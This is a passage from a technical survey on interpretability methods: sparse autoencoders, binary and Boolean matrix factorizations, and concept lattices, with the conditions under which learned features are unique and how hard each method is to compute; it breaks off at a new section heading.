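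An L1 penalty can favor combining features that occur together. Suppose the "dog" and "labrador" directions are perpendicular and a labrador activates both with strength 1, for a total L1 penalty of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them reproduces the same activation with strength 1.41. The SAE can therefore lower the penalty by using this combined latent for labradors and keeping the "dog" latent for other dogs. The "dog" latent then doesn't fire on labradors, an effect called feature absorption. With more latents available, every breed can have its own and the "dog" latent may disappear, which is called feature splitting.

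Splitting has no natural end under this objective, because whenever two latents with different directions fire on the same input, using a new latent that points directly at that activation would lower the loss. Dorrell shows that with unlimited width, an optimal dictionary can have a separate entry for every data point.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. He found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on the training data, but he did find violations on French and German text, code, and activations from other layers. So an SAE trained with the L1 objective should have no hierarchical pairs, whether or not the network represents a hierarchy. A concept lattice, by contrast, keeps hierarchical relations as part of its order.

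Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and he derived them for the L1 objective with an ideal encoder. Peng and colleagues reach a different conclusion for dictionaries that minimize squared error with a fixed number of active entries. They prove that a large dictionary correctly identifies when parent and child features are active if the fixed number matches the true number of active features and the features' strengths vary enough. This objective does not penalize activation strength, and when enough entries can be active, merging a parent and child into one latent has less benefit.

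Experiments by Peng and colleagues support this. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models and looked for known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. SAEs of the two largest sizes recovered features best at every level of the hierarchies. As width increased, a latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate and then improved, but this dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest. Feature splitting may therefore often come from setting k, the number of active latents, too low.

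Even then, the directions of a hierarchy are not unique. If a child feature with direction c is active only when its parent p is, part of p can move from one to the other:

z₁p + z₂c = (z₁ + λz₂)p + z₂(c − λp).

Both sides use two latents that fire on exactly the same inputs. The firing pattern is determined, but the child's direction and the parent's strength depend on an arbitrary λ.

### Stable latents and the network's own features

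If the latents in an SAE matched the network's features one to one, with none missing, every run would give the same dictionary. Full recovery therefore requires runs to agree, but a run can find all the true features among its latents even if other runs give different dictionaries. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 true directions. The best-matching 80 latents had a mean cosine of 0.95 with the true directions, but the spare latents varied from run to run, and agreement between runs was only 0.77.

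Two SAEs can also agree without having recovered the true features. If both reached the optimum for the dogs and labradors, both would lack a latent for dogs in general. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, normally gives the same answer every time on the same data, but its answer depends heavily on the dataset. When Peng and colleagues compared directions across different training datasets, 26 to 59 percent matched for SAEs and a median of 1 percent matched for PCA. Agreement across datasets is better evidence of recovery than agreement across seeds, because an artefact of one dataset is less likely to appear with another, but the SAEs still share an objective and any distortions it causes.

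Wang and colleagues measured how closely SAE runs agreed with each other and with the truth in a toy problem with 100 known directions in 80 dimensions. Ordinary SAEs had a mean similarity of 0.572 to each other and only 0.479 to the true directions, which suggests that the runs shared some errors. Runs of a variant that trains its latents in a fixed order were only slightly more similar to each other, at 0.664, but their similarity to the true directions was 0.814.

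## When binary and Boolean factorizations are unique

An SAE relies on sparsity to stop its latents from mixing features. Restricting codes to 0 and 1 also limits mixing, because a mixture of two on/off features usually takes other values. In some cases, the activations determine the features exactly, even if the codes are not sparse.

### Two on/off features

Suppose a layer represents two features with directions d₁ and d₂ and no offset, and the activations 0, d₁, d₂ and d₁ + d₂ all occur and are all different. Another 0/1 code for these activations, with directions d₁′ and d₂′, can only produce 0, d₁′, d₂′ and d₁′ + d₂′, so these must be the same four points. Their sum is both 2(d₁ + d₂) and 2(d₁′ + d₂′), so d₁′ + d₂′ = d₁ + d₂. The two remaining nonzero points must then match as well, so the features are unique up to their order.

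Reconstruction alone doesn't determine the directions of an SAE with two latents. If neither d₁ nor d₂ is a multiple of the other, any two directions that form a wider wedge around them can rebuild all four points with positive strengths, so the choice among these pairs depends on the sparsity objective.

If the binary code has an offset μ, the four activations are the corners of a parallelogram, and any corner can serve as the offset. Moving the offset from μ to μ + d₁ turns d₁ into −d₁ and replaces feature 1 with its complement, as with "c is missing" in the small table earlier. The features still divide the tokens into the same groups, so only the choice of which group to call "on" is undetermined.

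The result changes if the two features never occur together. Without the point d₁ + d₂, three dictionaries fit equally well:

| Activation | Code with d₁, d₂ | Code with d₁, d₂ − d₁ | Code with d₂, d₁ − d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| d₁ | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| d₂ | 01 | 11 | 10 |

Only a preference for sparse codes favours the first dictionary, and that preference can select the wrong one. Suppose d₂ is the activation for labradors and d₁ is the activation for all other dogs. The first dictionary then has the features "other dog" and "labrador", while the second has "dog" and "labrador". If the network represents a labrador as a dog with something added, the second dictionary is correct, and choosing the sparser one repeats the feature absorption seen in SAEs. The 0/1 restriction still reduces the ambiguity somewhat, because it leaves only three possibilities, whereas in an SAE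 any amount λ of the parent feature's direction ("dog") could move to the child ("labrador").

### Many features with independent directions

Suppose there are r features, and column zᵢ of the code matrix Z records whether feature i is on for each token. If the r directions are linearly independent, the columns of X span the same space as the columns of Z. Any other exact 0/1 code with r features must also span that space, so each of its columns is a linear combination of z₁, …, zᵣ. The features are therefore unique if the only such combinations made up entirely of 0s and 1s are the zᵢ themselves and the zero column. Jaffe, Weiss and colleagues (2018) call such a code rigid in *Learning Binary Latent Variable Models*.

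A 0/1 code is not rigid, and so cannot be unique, when any two of its features are mutually exclusive or nested, no matter how many tokens the researcher collects. If features 1 and 2 never occur together, z₁ + z₂ is another 0/1 column. If feature 2 occurs only when feature 1 does, z₁ − z₂ is another 0/1 column. Language has many such pairs, since a token can't be both "the" and "dog", and every labrador is a dog.

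Jaffe and colleagues show that rigidity is guaranteed if each feature occurs alone on some token and each pair occurs together on some token with everything else off. If a combination of features takes only the values 0 and 1, the single-feature tokens force every coefficient to be 0 or 1, and the pair tokens prevent two coefficients from both being 1. This takes r(r + 1)/2 different codes for r features, or about 8.4 million for 4,096 features. A language model with 40 features active on every token would never produce any of these codes, but rigidity is possible without meeting this condition.

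Their method also works with noisy activations, estimating the directions from averages of the activations and of products of two and three activation values. Given rigidity and one further condition on the codes, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n tokens, at any level of Gaussian noise. The method allows correlated features, unlike many older methods. Jaffe and colleagues suggest that an always-on feature could represent an offset, but strictly speaking this breaks rigidity, because 1 − zᵢ is then also a combination of the columns. This is the same ambiguity between a feature and its complement as in the parallelogram.

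Slawski, Hein and Lutsik (2014), in *Matrix factorization with Binary Components*, prove uniqueness under separability, which looks like a weaker condition because it only requires each feature to occur alone on at least one token. In the two-feature case, d₁ and d₂ both occurred alone and the code was still ambiguous. Slawski and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by also requiring the dictionary's r values for each unit to sum to 1, which rules out combinations such as z₁ + z₂. This constraint fits their application, separating the cell types in blood samples, because the proportions of the types sum to 1. There is no reason to expect a network's feature directions to satisfy it.

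Under the same rule, Slawski and colleagues also consider random codes in which each feature is on with probability 1/2 for each token. Such a code is unique with high probability once the number of tokens exceeds the number of features by some constant. Uniqueness is most likely to fail because z₁ + z₂ − z₃ contains only 0s and 1s for some three features. For any given three features, this sum is 0 or 1 on a single token with probability 3/4, and on all n tokens with probability (3/4)ⁿ. Their simulations suggest that other probabilities also work if they are far enough from 0 and 1, but sparse features have probabilities close to 0.

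### Schur independence

Kueng and Tropp (2019), in *Binary Component Decomposition Part II*, give a condition that a researcher can check with ordinary linear algebra. It uses the fact that a column y contains only 0s and 1s exactly when squaring each entry changes nothing. For a combination y = q₁z₁ + q₂z₂ of two features, setting y² = y gives

q₁(q₁ − 1)z₁ + q₂(q₂ − 1)z₂ + 2q₁q₂z₁z₂ = 0,

where z₁z₂ is the column that marks the tokens with both features on. If z₁, z₂ and z₁z₂ are linearly independent, all three coefficients must be zero. Then q₁ and q₂ are each 0 or 1, and they cannot both be 1, so y is z₁, z₂ or zero.

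A code with r features is Schur independent if the r feature columns, the r(r − 1)/2 columns for pairs and a constant column of ones are all linearly independent. If the feature directions are also independent, the same calculation shows that the features are unique. The constant column extends the argument to an unknown offset, where the only new ambiguity is that zᵢ can be replaced by 1 − zᵢ. Schur independence requires at least 1 + r(r + 1)/2 tokens with different codes. This is far more than the random codes of Slawski and colleagues need, but Schur independence also gives Kueng and Tropp an efficient algorithm.

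Exclusive and nested features fail this test because z₁z₂ is zero for an exclusive pair and equals one of the two features for a nested pair. A code with exactly k entries on for every token, as in Quirke and colleagues' binary sparse coders, also fails, because its columns add up to k times the constant column. This failure is harmless if every combination of k features occurs. The only new 0/1 columns are then the constant and the complements of the features, and using them would break the rule that exactly k entries are on, unless k is half of r.

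Kueng and Tropp point out that every matrix has a huge number of exact 0/1 codes if there can be as many features as tokens. An exact code with only as many features as the rank r of X is more informative. Only finitely many r-dimensional spaces have a basis of 0/1 columns, so a typical low-rank matrix has no such code, and finding one would be good evidence that the features really are on or off. With real activations the code would only be approximate. Kueng and Tropp can handle data in which some entries are badly wrong. In a network one would expect small errors spread over all entries, and they leave that case to future work.

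Luh (2026), in *Linear Independence of Random Boolean Tensor Powers at the Dimension Threshold*, determines how much data random codes need to be Schur independent. The theorem is about random columns of +1s and −1s, and Luh applies it to the symmetric matrices that Kueng and Tropp (2021), in *Binary Component Decomposition Part I*, build from such columns. It also applies to 0/1 codes because flipping every sign in a row leaves all products of two entries in that row unchanged. If each of r features is on for half of the tokens, independently of the others, 1 + r(r + 1)/2 tokens are enough with a probability that approaches 1 as r grows. No smaller number can work, and earlier guarantees needed a larger, unspecified multiple of r². Luh's upper bound on the failure probability shrinks at a rate of about 1/√r, but Luh conjectures that the true probability is exponentially small.

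SAE latents are typically on for far fewer than half of the tokens, so Luh's theorem doesn't cover their codes. A rough calculation suggests that the amount of data is a smaller problem than features that exclude each other and so never occur together. If 4,096 features are each on for 1 percent of tokens, independently, a given pair occurs together on one token in 10,000. After about 200,000 tokens, every one of the 8.4 million pairs has probably occurred, and researchers train SAEs on billions of tokens.

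| Result | Condition on the codes | Tokens for r features | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slawski and colleagues, separable codes | each feature occurs alone; dictionary values sum to 1 for each unit | at least r | at least r |
| Slawski and colleagues, random codes | each feature on half the time; same rule for the dictionary | r plus a constant | at least r |
| Jaffe and colleagues | rigid | r(r + 1)/2 different codes in their example; fewer can be enough | at least r |
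| Kueng and Tropp | Schur independent | at least 1 + r(r + 1)/2 | at least r |
| Luh, combined with Kueng and Tropp | each feature on half the time | 1 + r(r + 1)/2 is enough for large r | at least r |

The last column shows the most serious limitation. Slawski and colleagues, Jaffe and colleagues, and Kueng and Tropp all assume that the r directions are linearly independent, which is impossible with more features than dimensions. Luh's theorem covers only the codes, and extending it to the uniqueness of the dictionary requires the same assumption. So none of these guarantees applies to a full set of features in superposition.

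The first step of the argument needs this assumption because, with more features than dimensions, the columns of X span only part of the space spanned by z₁, …, zᵣ, and that part may not contain the column of any true feature. For a layer with 768 dimensions, the theorems cover at most 768 features, but Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on a layer of that size. Schur independence for 768 features would require about 295,000 different codes, which are easy to collect.

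### More features than dimensions

Superposition alone doesn't make a 0/1 code ambiguous. The argument for two features needed only four different sums, so it also works in one dimension with d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 2. The activations are then 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each has exactly one code. If the strengths could be any positive numbers, an activation of 3 could be split between the two features in many ways. The earlier example of superposition, where the network stored f₁ − f₂, is ambiguous because its directions, 1 and −1, cancel exactly. With directions 1 and −0.9, all four cases would give different activations.

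*Identifiability for Blind Source Separation of Multiple Finite Alphabet Linear Mixtures* (Behr and Munk, 2015) extends this to any number of features in a single dimension. In the basic setting, the directions are positive numbers, called weights, that sum to 1. The weights and codes are unique if different codes always have different sums and each feature occurs alone at least once.

The proof recovers the weights from smallest to largest. Suppose the true weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the observed activations are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The smallest activation, 0.1, must be a weight. The next, 0.3, can't be made from 0.1 alone, so it is also a weight. The activation 0.4 is the sum of these two, but 0.6 can't be made from them, so it is the third weight. The remaining activation, 0.9, is the sum of 0.3 and 0.6. The procedure doesn't require the number of features in advance.

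A factorization can become unique with very little data. Behr and Munk simulated a mixture of three signals, each switching at random between two values, and found that the solution became unique after 4.4 observations on average. But a network's directions can have either sign, and their sufficient condition then also requires inputs that produce the smallest and largest possible sums. The largest sum requires every feature with a positive weight to be on at once, which would never happen with sparse features.

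If a dictionary is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, different codes all have different sums with probability 1, even in one dimension. Two different codes have the same sum only if the directions satisfy a particular linear equation, which happens with probability zero, and there are only finitely many pairs of codes. The problem is that the sums may be extremely close together.

Let g be the smallest distance between the sums of two different codes, which Behr and Munk call the alphabet separation boundary. A code with r entries can take 2ʳ values. If every direction has length 1, at least half of the sums lie within √(r/2) of their centre. Balls of radius g/2 around the sums cannot overlap, and comparing their total volume with the space available gives

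g ≤ √(2r) / (2^((r − 1)/m) − 1).

The gap therefore shrinks exponentially with r/m, the number of features per dimension. For 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, the bound is 2.3, which is no restriction because switching a single feature moves the activation by only 1. For 32,768 features, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, which is smaller than the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. The same volume argument applies to any sizeable share of the codes, so nearly every code has a neighbour about this close. The true code may exist and be unique, but even slight noise would make it impossible to find.

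Sparsity solves this problem by removing most of the competing codes. If exactly 32 of the 32,768 features are on at a time, there are about 2³⁶² possible codes instead of 2³²⁷⁶⁸. That is less than half a bit per dimension, so the volume argument no longer implies that some sums must be close. If the dictionary also satisfies the restricted isometry property for codes with 64 nonzero entries, any two sums are at least √(2(1 − δ)) apart. When the noise is smaller than half that distance, the nearest sum gives exactly the right code. Under the same conditions, an SAE's graded strengths can only be approximately right. In superposition, binary codes need sparsity about as much as SAEs do, but if the features really are on or off, sparsity can allow binary codes to be recovered exactly despite noise.

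This argument requires a known dictionary. The uniqueness theorems for SAEs do not directly apply to learning the dictionary from sparse on/off features. Nelson et al. and Peng et al. both assume that strengths vary within each combination of features, so that the combination traces out a region of activation space, whereas an on/off combination contributes only one point. Neither set of theorems therefore covers sparse on/off features in superposition with noise.

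### Unique Boolean factorizations

BMF does not need linearly independent directions, but OR loses information whenever patterns overlap. DeSantis, Skau and colleagues (2021) show in *Factorization of Binary Matrices* that a factorization can have unique patterns (the dictionary) without unique weights (the code), and vice versa.

To determine when the patterns are unique, they look at all the rows that a dictionary can produce with OR. If the table has Boolean rank r, its patterns are unique exactly when only one collection of rows generated by r patterns contains every row of the table. To determine when the code is unique, they introduce a property called freeness. A set of patterns is free if different nonempty selections from it always have different ORs. Given a dictionary, the code is unique exactly when, for each token, the patterns that fit inside its row are free.

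One of their examples has the patterns 1100, 1001 and 0111. A token with all four units on could contain the first and third patterns, the second and third, or all three, so its code is ambiguous. Nested patterns are never free, because adding the smaller pattern to the larger one changes nothing. If the units for "dog" are a subset of those for "labrador", you can't tell from a labrador's row whether the "dog" factor is on.

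DeSantis and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for both parts to be unique. A table with Boolean rank r has a unique factorization into r factors if some r tokens and r units form a block with exactly one 1 in each row and each column. Two of these 1s can't belong to the same factor, because the rectangle containing both would also contain a 0, so each of the r factors covers exactly one of them. The token for that 1 contains no other factor, and the unit belongs to no other factor. The token's row therefore gives the factor's whole pattern, and the unit's column shows every token where the factor is on.

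The earlier 3-by-3 table, with rows 110, 111 and 011, has Boolean rank 2 and meets this condition because tokens t1 and t3 with units a and c form the block 10, 01. The condition is much harder to meet in a network. It requires a unit that responds to only one factor, which is unlikely if neurons are polysemantic, and a token on which only one factor is on.

A table with just two tokens and two units can already have several factorizations:

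| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | 1 | 1 |
| t2 | 0 | 1 |

The Boolean rank is again 2. One pattern has to be {b}, because b is the only unit on for t2. The other can be {a}, with t1 using both patterns, or {a, b}, with t1 using either {a, b} alone or both patterns. This gives three exact factorizations. Requiring each factor to be a formal concept leaves only the last one, with {b} on for both tokens and {a, b} on for t1.

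This requirement doesn't always make the factorization unique. DeSantis and colleagues give a table with the rows 1100, 1010, 0101 and 0011, which needs four factors. Each factor can be one token with its two units, or each can be one unit with its two tokens. All eight of these rectangles are formal concepts, so the two factorizations are equally valid.

Changing a single entry can also make a factorization no longer unique. The table with rows 1100, 1100, 0010 and 0001 has only one factorization into three factors. Changing the third row to 0011 removes this uniqueness because it puts a copy of the ambiguous 2-by-2 table in the lower right corner. When a researcher thresholds activations, one value close to the threshold can cause this change. DeSantis and colleagues conclude that a stable approximate factorization is often more useful than an exact one, and propose a method called BMFk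 that chooses the number of factors by how stable they are. On synthetic tables with unique factorizations, BMFk found the right number of factors and recovered them accurately. With added noise, its factors still correlated highly with the true ones.

### Concept lattices and the choice of threshold

A concept lattice has none of these ambiguities once the table is fixed, but the choice of threshold can change it completely. Suppose that units a and b have activations of 0.9 and 0.4 on token t1, and 0.2 and 0.8 on token t2. Three thresholds give three different lattices:

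| Threshold | Row for t1 | Row for t2 | Formal concepts | Relation between the units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 11 | 1 | always on together |
| 0.3 | 11 | 01 | 2 | a is on only when b is |
| 0.5 | 10 | 01 | 4 | never on together |

Each lattice describes its table correctly and completely, but the lattices differ in whether a and b are equivalent, nested or mutually exclusive. A relation that holds over a wide range of thresholds is better evidence about the network than one that appears at only one threshold.

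## How hard each factorization is to compute

Even if the data determine the features uniquely, a computer may not be able to find them in a reasonable time. Finding the best solution is NP-hard for SAEs, binary codes and BMF. FCA involves no optimization, but its output can be far too long to list.

### A hard case that three methods share

Finding a code with few active entries is hard even when the dictionary is known. For example, a layer might have 3k units and a dictionary in which every entry is 1 on three units and 0 elsewhere. If the activation is 1 on every unit, rebuilding it exactly with at most k active entries requires k entries that don't overlap, because each covers only three units. Each active entry must then have strength 1. Finding the code therefore means choosing k triples that together contain every unit exactly once, which is the NP-complete problem exact cover by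 3-sets.

This argument works for graded strengths, for strengths of 0 and 1, and for patterns combined with OR, so restricting the code to 0 and 1 doesn't remove the difficulty. Without the limit on active entries, the methods differ in difficulty. An exact Boolean code is easy to find by switching on every pattern that fits inside the token's row, and an exact code with graded strengths is easy to find by linear programming. Finding an exact binary code with a real-valued dictionary stays hard even in one dimension. If the directions are whole numbers, it means choosing numbers from a list that add up to a target, which is the NP-complete subset-sum problem.

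Learning the dictionary is hard too. If exactly one entry is active for each token, a binary code replaces each activation with one of r vectors. Choosing the best vectors is then k-means clustering, which is NP-hard even with two clusters. The same restriction turns BMF into clustering of 0/1 rows, which is NP-complete with two clusters (Fomin, Golovach and Panolan, 2018, *Parameterized Low-Rank Binary Matrix Approximation*). Dictionary learning with graded strengths is also NP-hard.

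### Covering a table with rectangles

A 0/1 table can be drawn as a bipartite graph, with tokens on one side, units on the other and an edge for every 1. A rectangle of ones is a biclique, meaning a set of tokens and a set of units with every possible edge between them. The Boolean rank is the smallest number of bicliques that cover all the edges. Parnas credits James Orlin with proving in 1977 that this problem is NP-complete.

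The proof starts from a different problem, finding the fewest cliques (sets of vertices that are all joined to each other) that together contain every vertex of an ordinary graph. The graph can be written as a table with one row and one column per vertex, and with ones on the diagonal and wherever two vertices are joined. If a rectangle of ones contains the diagonal cells of two vertices, it also contains the cell where one vertex's row meets the other's column, so the two are joined. The vertices whose diagonal cells lie in the same rectangle therefore form a clique, and the smallest number of rectangles that cover the diagonal equals the smallest number of cliques that contain every vertex.

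The ones off the diagonal also need covering. A complete proof can add a row and column for each of them, arranged so that the new cells require a separate rectangle, which can also cover the old cell. The Boolean rank of the enlarged table is then the number of cliques plus the number of off-diagonal ones. Parnas's short version omits this step and treats the Boolean rank as equal to the number of cliques. This fails for four vertices joined in a ring, where two cliques contain all the vertices but the original table has Boolean rank 4.

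Approximating the Boolean rank is almost as hard as computing it. In *Nearly Tight Approximability Results for Minimum Biclique Cover and Partition*, Chalermsook, Heydrich and colleagues prove that approximating the Boolean rank of an n × n table within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for every ε above zero. They start with graphs for which the number of cliques needed to cover the graph is hard to approximate, and multiply each graph by itself many times. Each multiplication widens the gap between graphs that need few cliques and graphs that need many, while covering the off-diagonal 1s adds comparatively few rectangles.

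The result is so strong because simply using one pattern per row already comes within a factor of n of the minimum number of patterns. The best guarantee in Chandran, Issac and Karrenbauer (2016), *On the Parameterized Complexity of Biclique Cover and Partition*, is a factor of about n/log n, which follows from a simple argument. OR can combine r patterns into at most 2ʳ different rows, so a table with n different rows has a Boolean rank of at least log₂ n. One pattern per row is therefore at most n/log₂ n times as many as necessary. For a table with 32,768 different rows, this guarantees only that the answer is within a factor of about 2,200 of the minimum.

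### A small, fixed number of factors

Researchers often fix the number of factors, r, and try to minimize the number of wrong cells. Miettinen and Neumann explain why no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error within any given multiple of the minimum, unless P = NP. When the minimum is zero, such an algorithm would have to reach zero error, so it would decide whether the Boolean rank is at most r, which is an NP-complete problem.

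Minimizing the error is NP-complete even for a single binary factor, although the singular value decomposition quickly finds the best single factor for a real matrix. *Approximation Schemes for Low-Rank Binary Matrix Approximation Problems* (Fomin, Golovach and colleagues, 2018) mentions a simple method for the single-factor case that has at most twice the minimum error. It tries each column of the binary matrix as one half of the factor and keeps the best.

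For any fixed number of patterns r, one algorithm for Boolean matrix factorization (BMF) gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum error, in time proportional to the size of the table. It treats BMF as a clustering problem with 2ʳ cluster centres, one for each combination of patterns, and requires the centres to be ORs of the same r patterns. It uses random samples of the data to find good centres.

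The time per cell grows doubly exponentially with the number of factors, r. Miettinen and Neumann point out that 2^(2^r) exceeds 3 × 10³⁸ when r is 7, and they consider such algorithms impractical.

Chandran and colleagues show that exact algorithms can't avoid this doubly exponential growth if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for v variables that satisfy a list of three-part clauses, and the hypothesis implies that solving it takes exponential time in v. They convert each 3-SAT problem into a table that has a Boolean rank of at most r exactly when the problem has a solution, with r proportional to only log v. An algorithm much faster than doubly exponential in r would therefore solve 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows.

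Fomin and colleagues cite another doubly exponential lower bound, which also assumes the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis. This hypothesis concerns how hard it is to find small, nearly isolated groups of vertices in a graph. The bound from Chandran and colleagues doesn't depend on it, and the result that Boolean rank is hard to approximate assumes only P ≠ NP.

Part of the difficulty comes from combining factors with OR. When 0/1 factors combine by ordinary addition instead, Chandran and colleagues' algorithm can guess a few independent rows of the code and derive the others with linear algebra. It takes about 2^(2r² + r log r + r) steps for r factors. For 20 factors that is roughly 2⁹⁰⁶ steps, compared with 2^(2^20), or 2^1,048,576, for the Boolean problem, and both are infeasible.

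### The number of formal concepts

FCA lists all the maximal rectangles instead of searching for a best set of them, but there can be exponentially many. For example, a table with n tokens and n units, in which token i lacks only unit i, has 2ⁿ formal concepts, one for each set of units. For any set M of units, the tokens that have all of M are the ones whose missing unit is outside M. The units those tokens share are exactly M, so M is the intent of a formal concept.

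BMF can describe the same table with few factors, using a cover from the proof by Chandran and colleagues. Number the tokens and units from 0 and write the numbers in binary. For each digit position, one factor pairs the tokens that have a 1 there with the units that have a 0, and another factor does the reverse. A token and a unit with different numbers differ in at least one digit, so some factor covers their cell. No factor covers a cell where the numbers are equal. A table of 1,024 tokens needs only 20 of these factors but has about 10³⁰⁸ formal concepts. An exact factorization needs only formal concepts, but choosing the right ones from the full list can be infeasible.

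Counting a table's concepts is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. There is therefore no generally fast way to find out how many concepts a table has before starting to list them.

Listing algorithms guarantee a limit on the wait between one concept and the next. Bernhard Ganter's NextClosure fixes an order for the units and lists the intents in a matching order. To find the next intent, it tries each absent unit from last to first, starting from the current intent each time. It adds the unit, drops all later ones, and finds every unit shared by the tokens that have the remaining units. The first result that brings in no unit earlier than the one just added is the next intent. On the earlier table with rows 110, 111 and 011, it gives {b}, {b, c}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}. The wait between concepts is at most proportional to the number of tokens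 times the square of the number of units, but the total time is still long if there are many concepts.

Sparsity keeps the number of concepts in an SAE's support far below the worst case, but there are still too many to list in practice. Suppose an SAE has 32,768 latents, and each of a billion tokens activates 32 of them at random. Each pair of latents then occurs together on about 920 tokens, and almost every pair is the intent of a concept, so pairs alone give over 500 million concepts. Each of the 5.9 trillion possible triples occurs on 0.85 tokens on average. About a fifth of them occur on two or more tokens, and nearly all of those are also intents, so the lattice has more than a trillion concepts even though the data have no structure.

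Listing only concepts with large extents makes the output manageable. In this example, requiring at least 10,000 tokens would leave only the individual latents and the top concept. With real data, any pair or triple of latents that passed such a threshold would occur together much more often than chance predicts. However, the list would omit relations among rare features.

### Searching for 0/1 columns

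The running time of Slawski and colleagues' algorithm for binary codes with a real dictionary grows exponentially with the number of features, r, but not with the size of the data. The algorithm requires the dictionary values for each unit to sum to 1, so all r columns of the code lie in a flat space of r − 1 dimensions, which it computes from the activations. It then selects r − 1 tokens whose values determine a column's values on all the others. A column must be 0 or 1 on each selected token, so there are 2^(r−1) candidates. For each candidate, the algorithm computes the values on the other tokens by linear algebra and checks whether they are all 0 or 1. With noisy data, it looks for the candidates whose values are closest to 0 or 1.

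For 20 features, there are 524,288 candidates, which a laptop can check easily. In noise-free data, most wrong candidates fail after a few tokens. But each additional feature doubles the number of candidates, so 1,000 features give about 5 × 10³⁰⁰. Hardware a thousand times faster could handle only ten more features.

Kueng and Tropp's method avoids this exponential step when the binary code is Schur independent, and runs in polynomial time. But like the algorithm of Slawski and colleagues, it can't handle more features than dimensions, so neither method can replace a typical SAE.

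### The encoder as a shortcut

With 32 of 32,768 latents active, an exhaustive search would have to compare about 2³⁶² sets of active latents for every token. An SAE's encoder avoids this search by computing a score for each latent, which takes about 25 million multiplications for a 768-dimensional activation. A TopK encoder then keeps the largest scores, without checking whether another combination of latents would reconstruct the activation better.

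This shortcut can miss good codes, which is why Nelson and colleagues' SAEs agreed much more closely on synthetic data with a slower search.

Gradient descent is a similar shortcut for learning the dictionary. After each batch of tokens, it changes the weights slightly to lower the loss on that batch. It may not find the best solution, and the solution it finds can depend on the starting weights. This dependence may partly explain the differences Paulo and Belrose found between runs.

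An SAE can learn from billions of tokens because it applies the same encoder weights to all of them. It can compute each code when needed and then discard it, so training memory doesn't grow with the number of tokens. A typical BMF algorithm instead treats every entry of the code matrix as a separate unknown.

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on 768-dimensional activations from Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. One run takes roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about seven hours, not counting the time to run the language model itself.

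The binary coders of Quirke and colleagues use the same kind of encoder as an SAE and also learn by gradient descent. A binary code with a real-valued dictionary can therefore be trained on about as much data as an SAE, even though finding the best such code is NP-hard.

### The largest tables for integer programming

Integer programming is the main tool for finding exact or nearly exact Boolean factorizations. A solver minimizes the number of wrong cells subject to linear constraints on whole-number variables. To prove that a solution is the best, it lets the variables take fractional values, which gives a lower bound on the error.

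Günlük, Hauser and Kovács (2021), in *Binary Matrix Factorisation and Completion via Integer Programming*, show that relaxing the most direct formulation of BMF to allow fractional entries gives no useful lower bound on the error. The solver can set every entry of the code and dictionary to one half, and the relaxed constraints then allow each factor to contribute anything from 0 to one half to a cell. If there are at least two factors, two of them can contribute one half each wherever the table has a 1, and every factor can contribute 0 elsewhere. The relaxed error is therefore zero for every table.

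Their alternative has one variable for every possible rectangle. A table of 50 rows and 20 columns has about 10²¹ of these, so the program starts with a few and adds others only when they could lower the error, a technique called column generation. This gives better bounds on the error and can prove that a factorization is optimal on small tables. On synthetic tables of at most 50 rows and 20 columns, the direct formulation reached its ten-minute limit on nearly all the noisy ones with five or ten factors, while column generation took between about one second and six minutes on average. The real table with the most cells was 226 × 92.

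Kolomvakis and colleagues give up the proof of optimality to handle larger tables. They fix the dictionary and use integer programming to find the best code, then fix the code and find the best dictionary, and repeat until the error stops falling. Changing either matrix alone cannot improve the final factorization, though changing both might. On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, the method took about 70 minutes for a 361 × 2,429 table of face images with 20 factors. It ran out of memory on a 10,729 × 8,200 table of words and documents.

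Their greedy method did finish on that table, in about two hours. But its 20 factors left only 4 percent fewer wrong cells than a table of all zeros would have, so an algorithm can finish on a large table without finding factors that explain much of it.

In *Hybrid restricted master problem for Boolean matrix factorisation*, Visscher, Forbes and Yau (2025) factorize much larger tables by restricting the choice of factors. Their program, bfact, clusters the columns to produce up to 20,000 candidate factors, then uses integer programming to choose among them. The selected factors mostly don't overlap, so a second step lets them share columns. The largest dataset records which genes are active in lung cells and has 121,894 rows and 14,495 columns. They also tried column generation, but it was too slow to be useful. They describe an exact version of the second step as intractable at this scale,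 even with the candidate factors already chosen.

| Method | Largest table | Factors or latents | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Günlük and colleagues, column generation | 226 × 92 | up to 10 | can prove optimality on small tables |
| Kolomvakis and colleagues, alternating integer programs | 361 × 2,429 | up to 20 | changing one matrix alone cannot help |
| Kolomvakis and colleagues, greedy | 10,729 × 8,200 | up to 20 | none |
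| Visscher and colleagues, bfact | 121,894 × 14,495 | selected automatically | none for the full problem |
| Paulo and Belrose, TopK SAE | 8 billion × 768 | 32,768 | none |

Worst-case hardness is therefore a poor reason to prefer SAEs to discrete methods, because an SAE doesn't solve its NP-hard problem either, and its output isn't guaranteed to be close to the best. In practice, a factorization needs a good approximate method that works at the required scale. Binary codes with a real dictionary have one because they can use the SAE's encoder, but the BMF methods in the table have handled far fewer rows and, where the number is known, far fewer factors.

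A researcher could run BMF on a sample of tokens, but the sample would contain little or no data on rare combinations of latents. In a sample of 121,894 tokens, a latent that fires on one token in 1,024 would appear about 119 times, which may be enough to identify it. If two such latents fire independently, they would appear together only about 0.1 times on average, so most such pairs would never occur in the sample. BMF could still find groups of latents that often fire together.

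## What Boolean matrix factorization has recovered in practice

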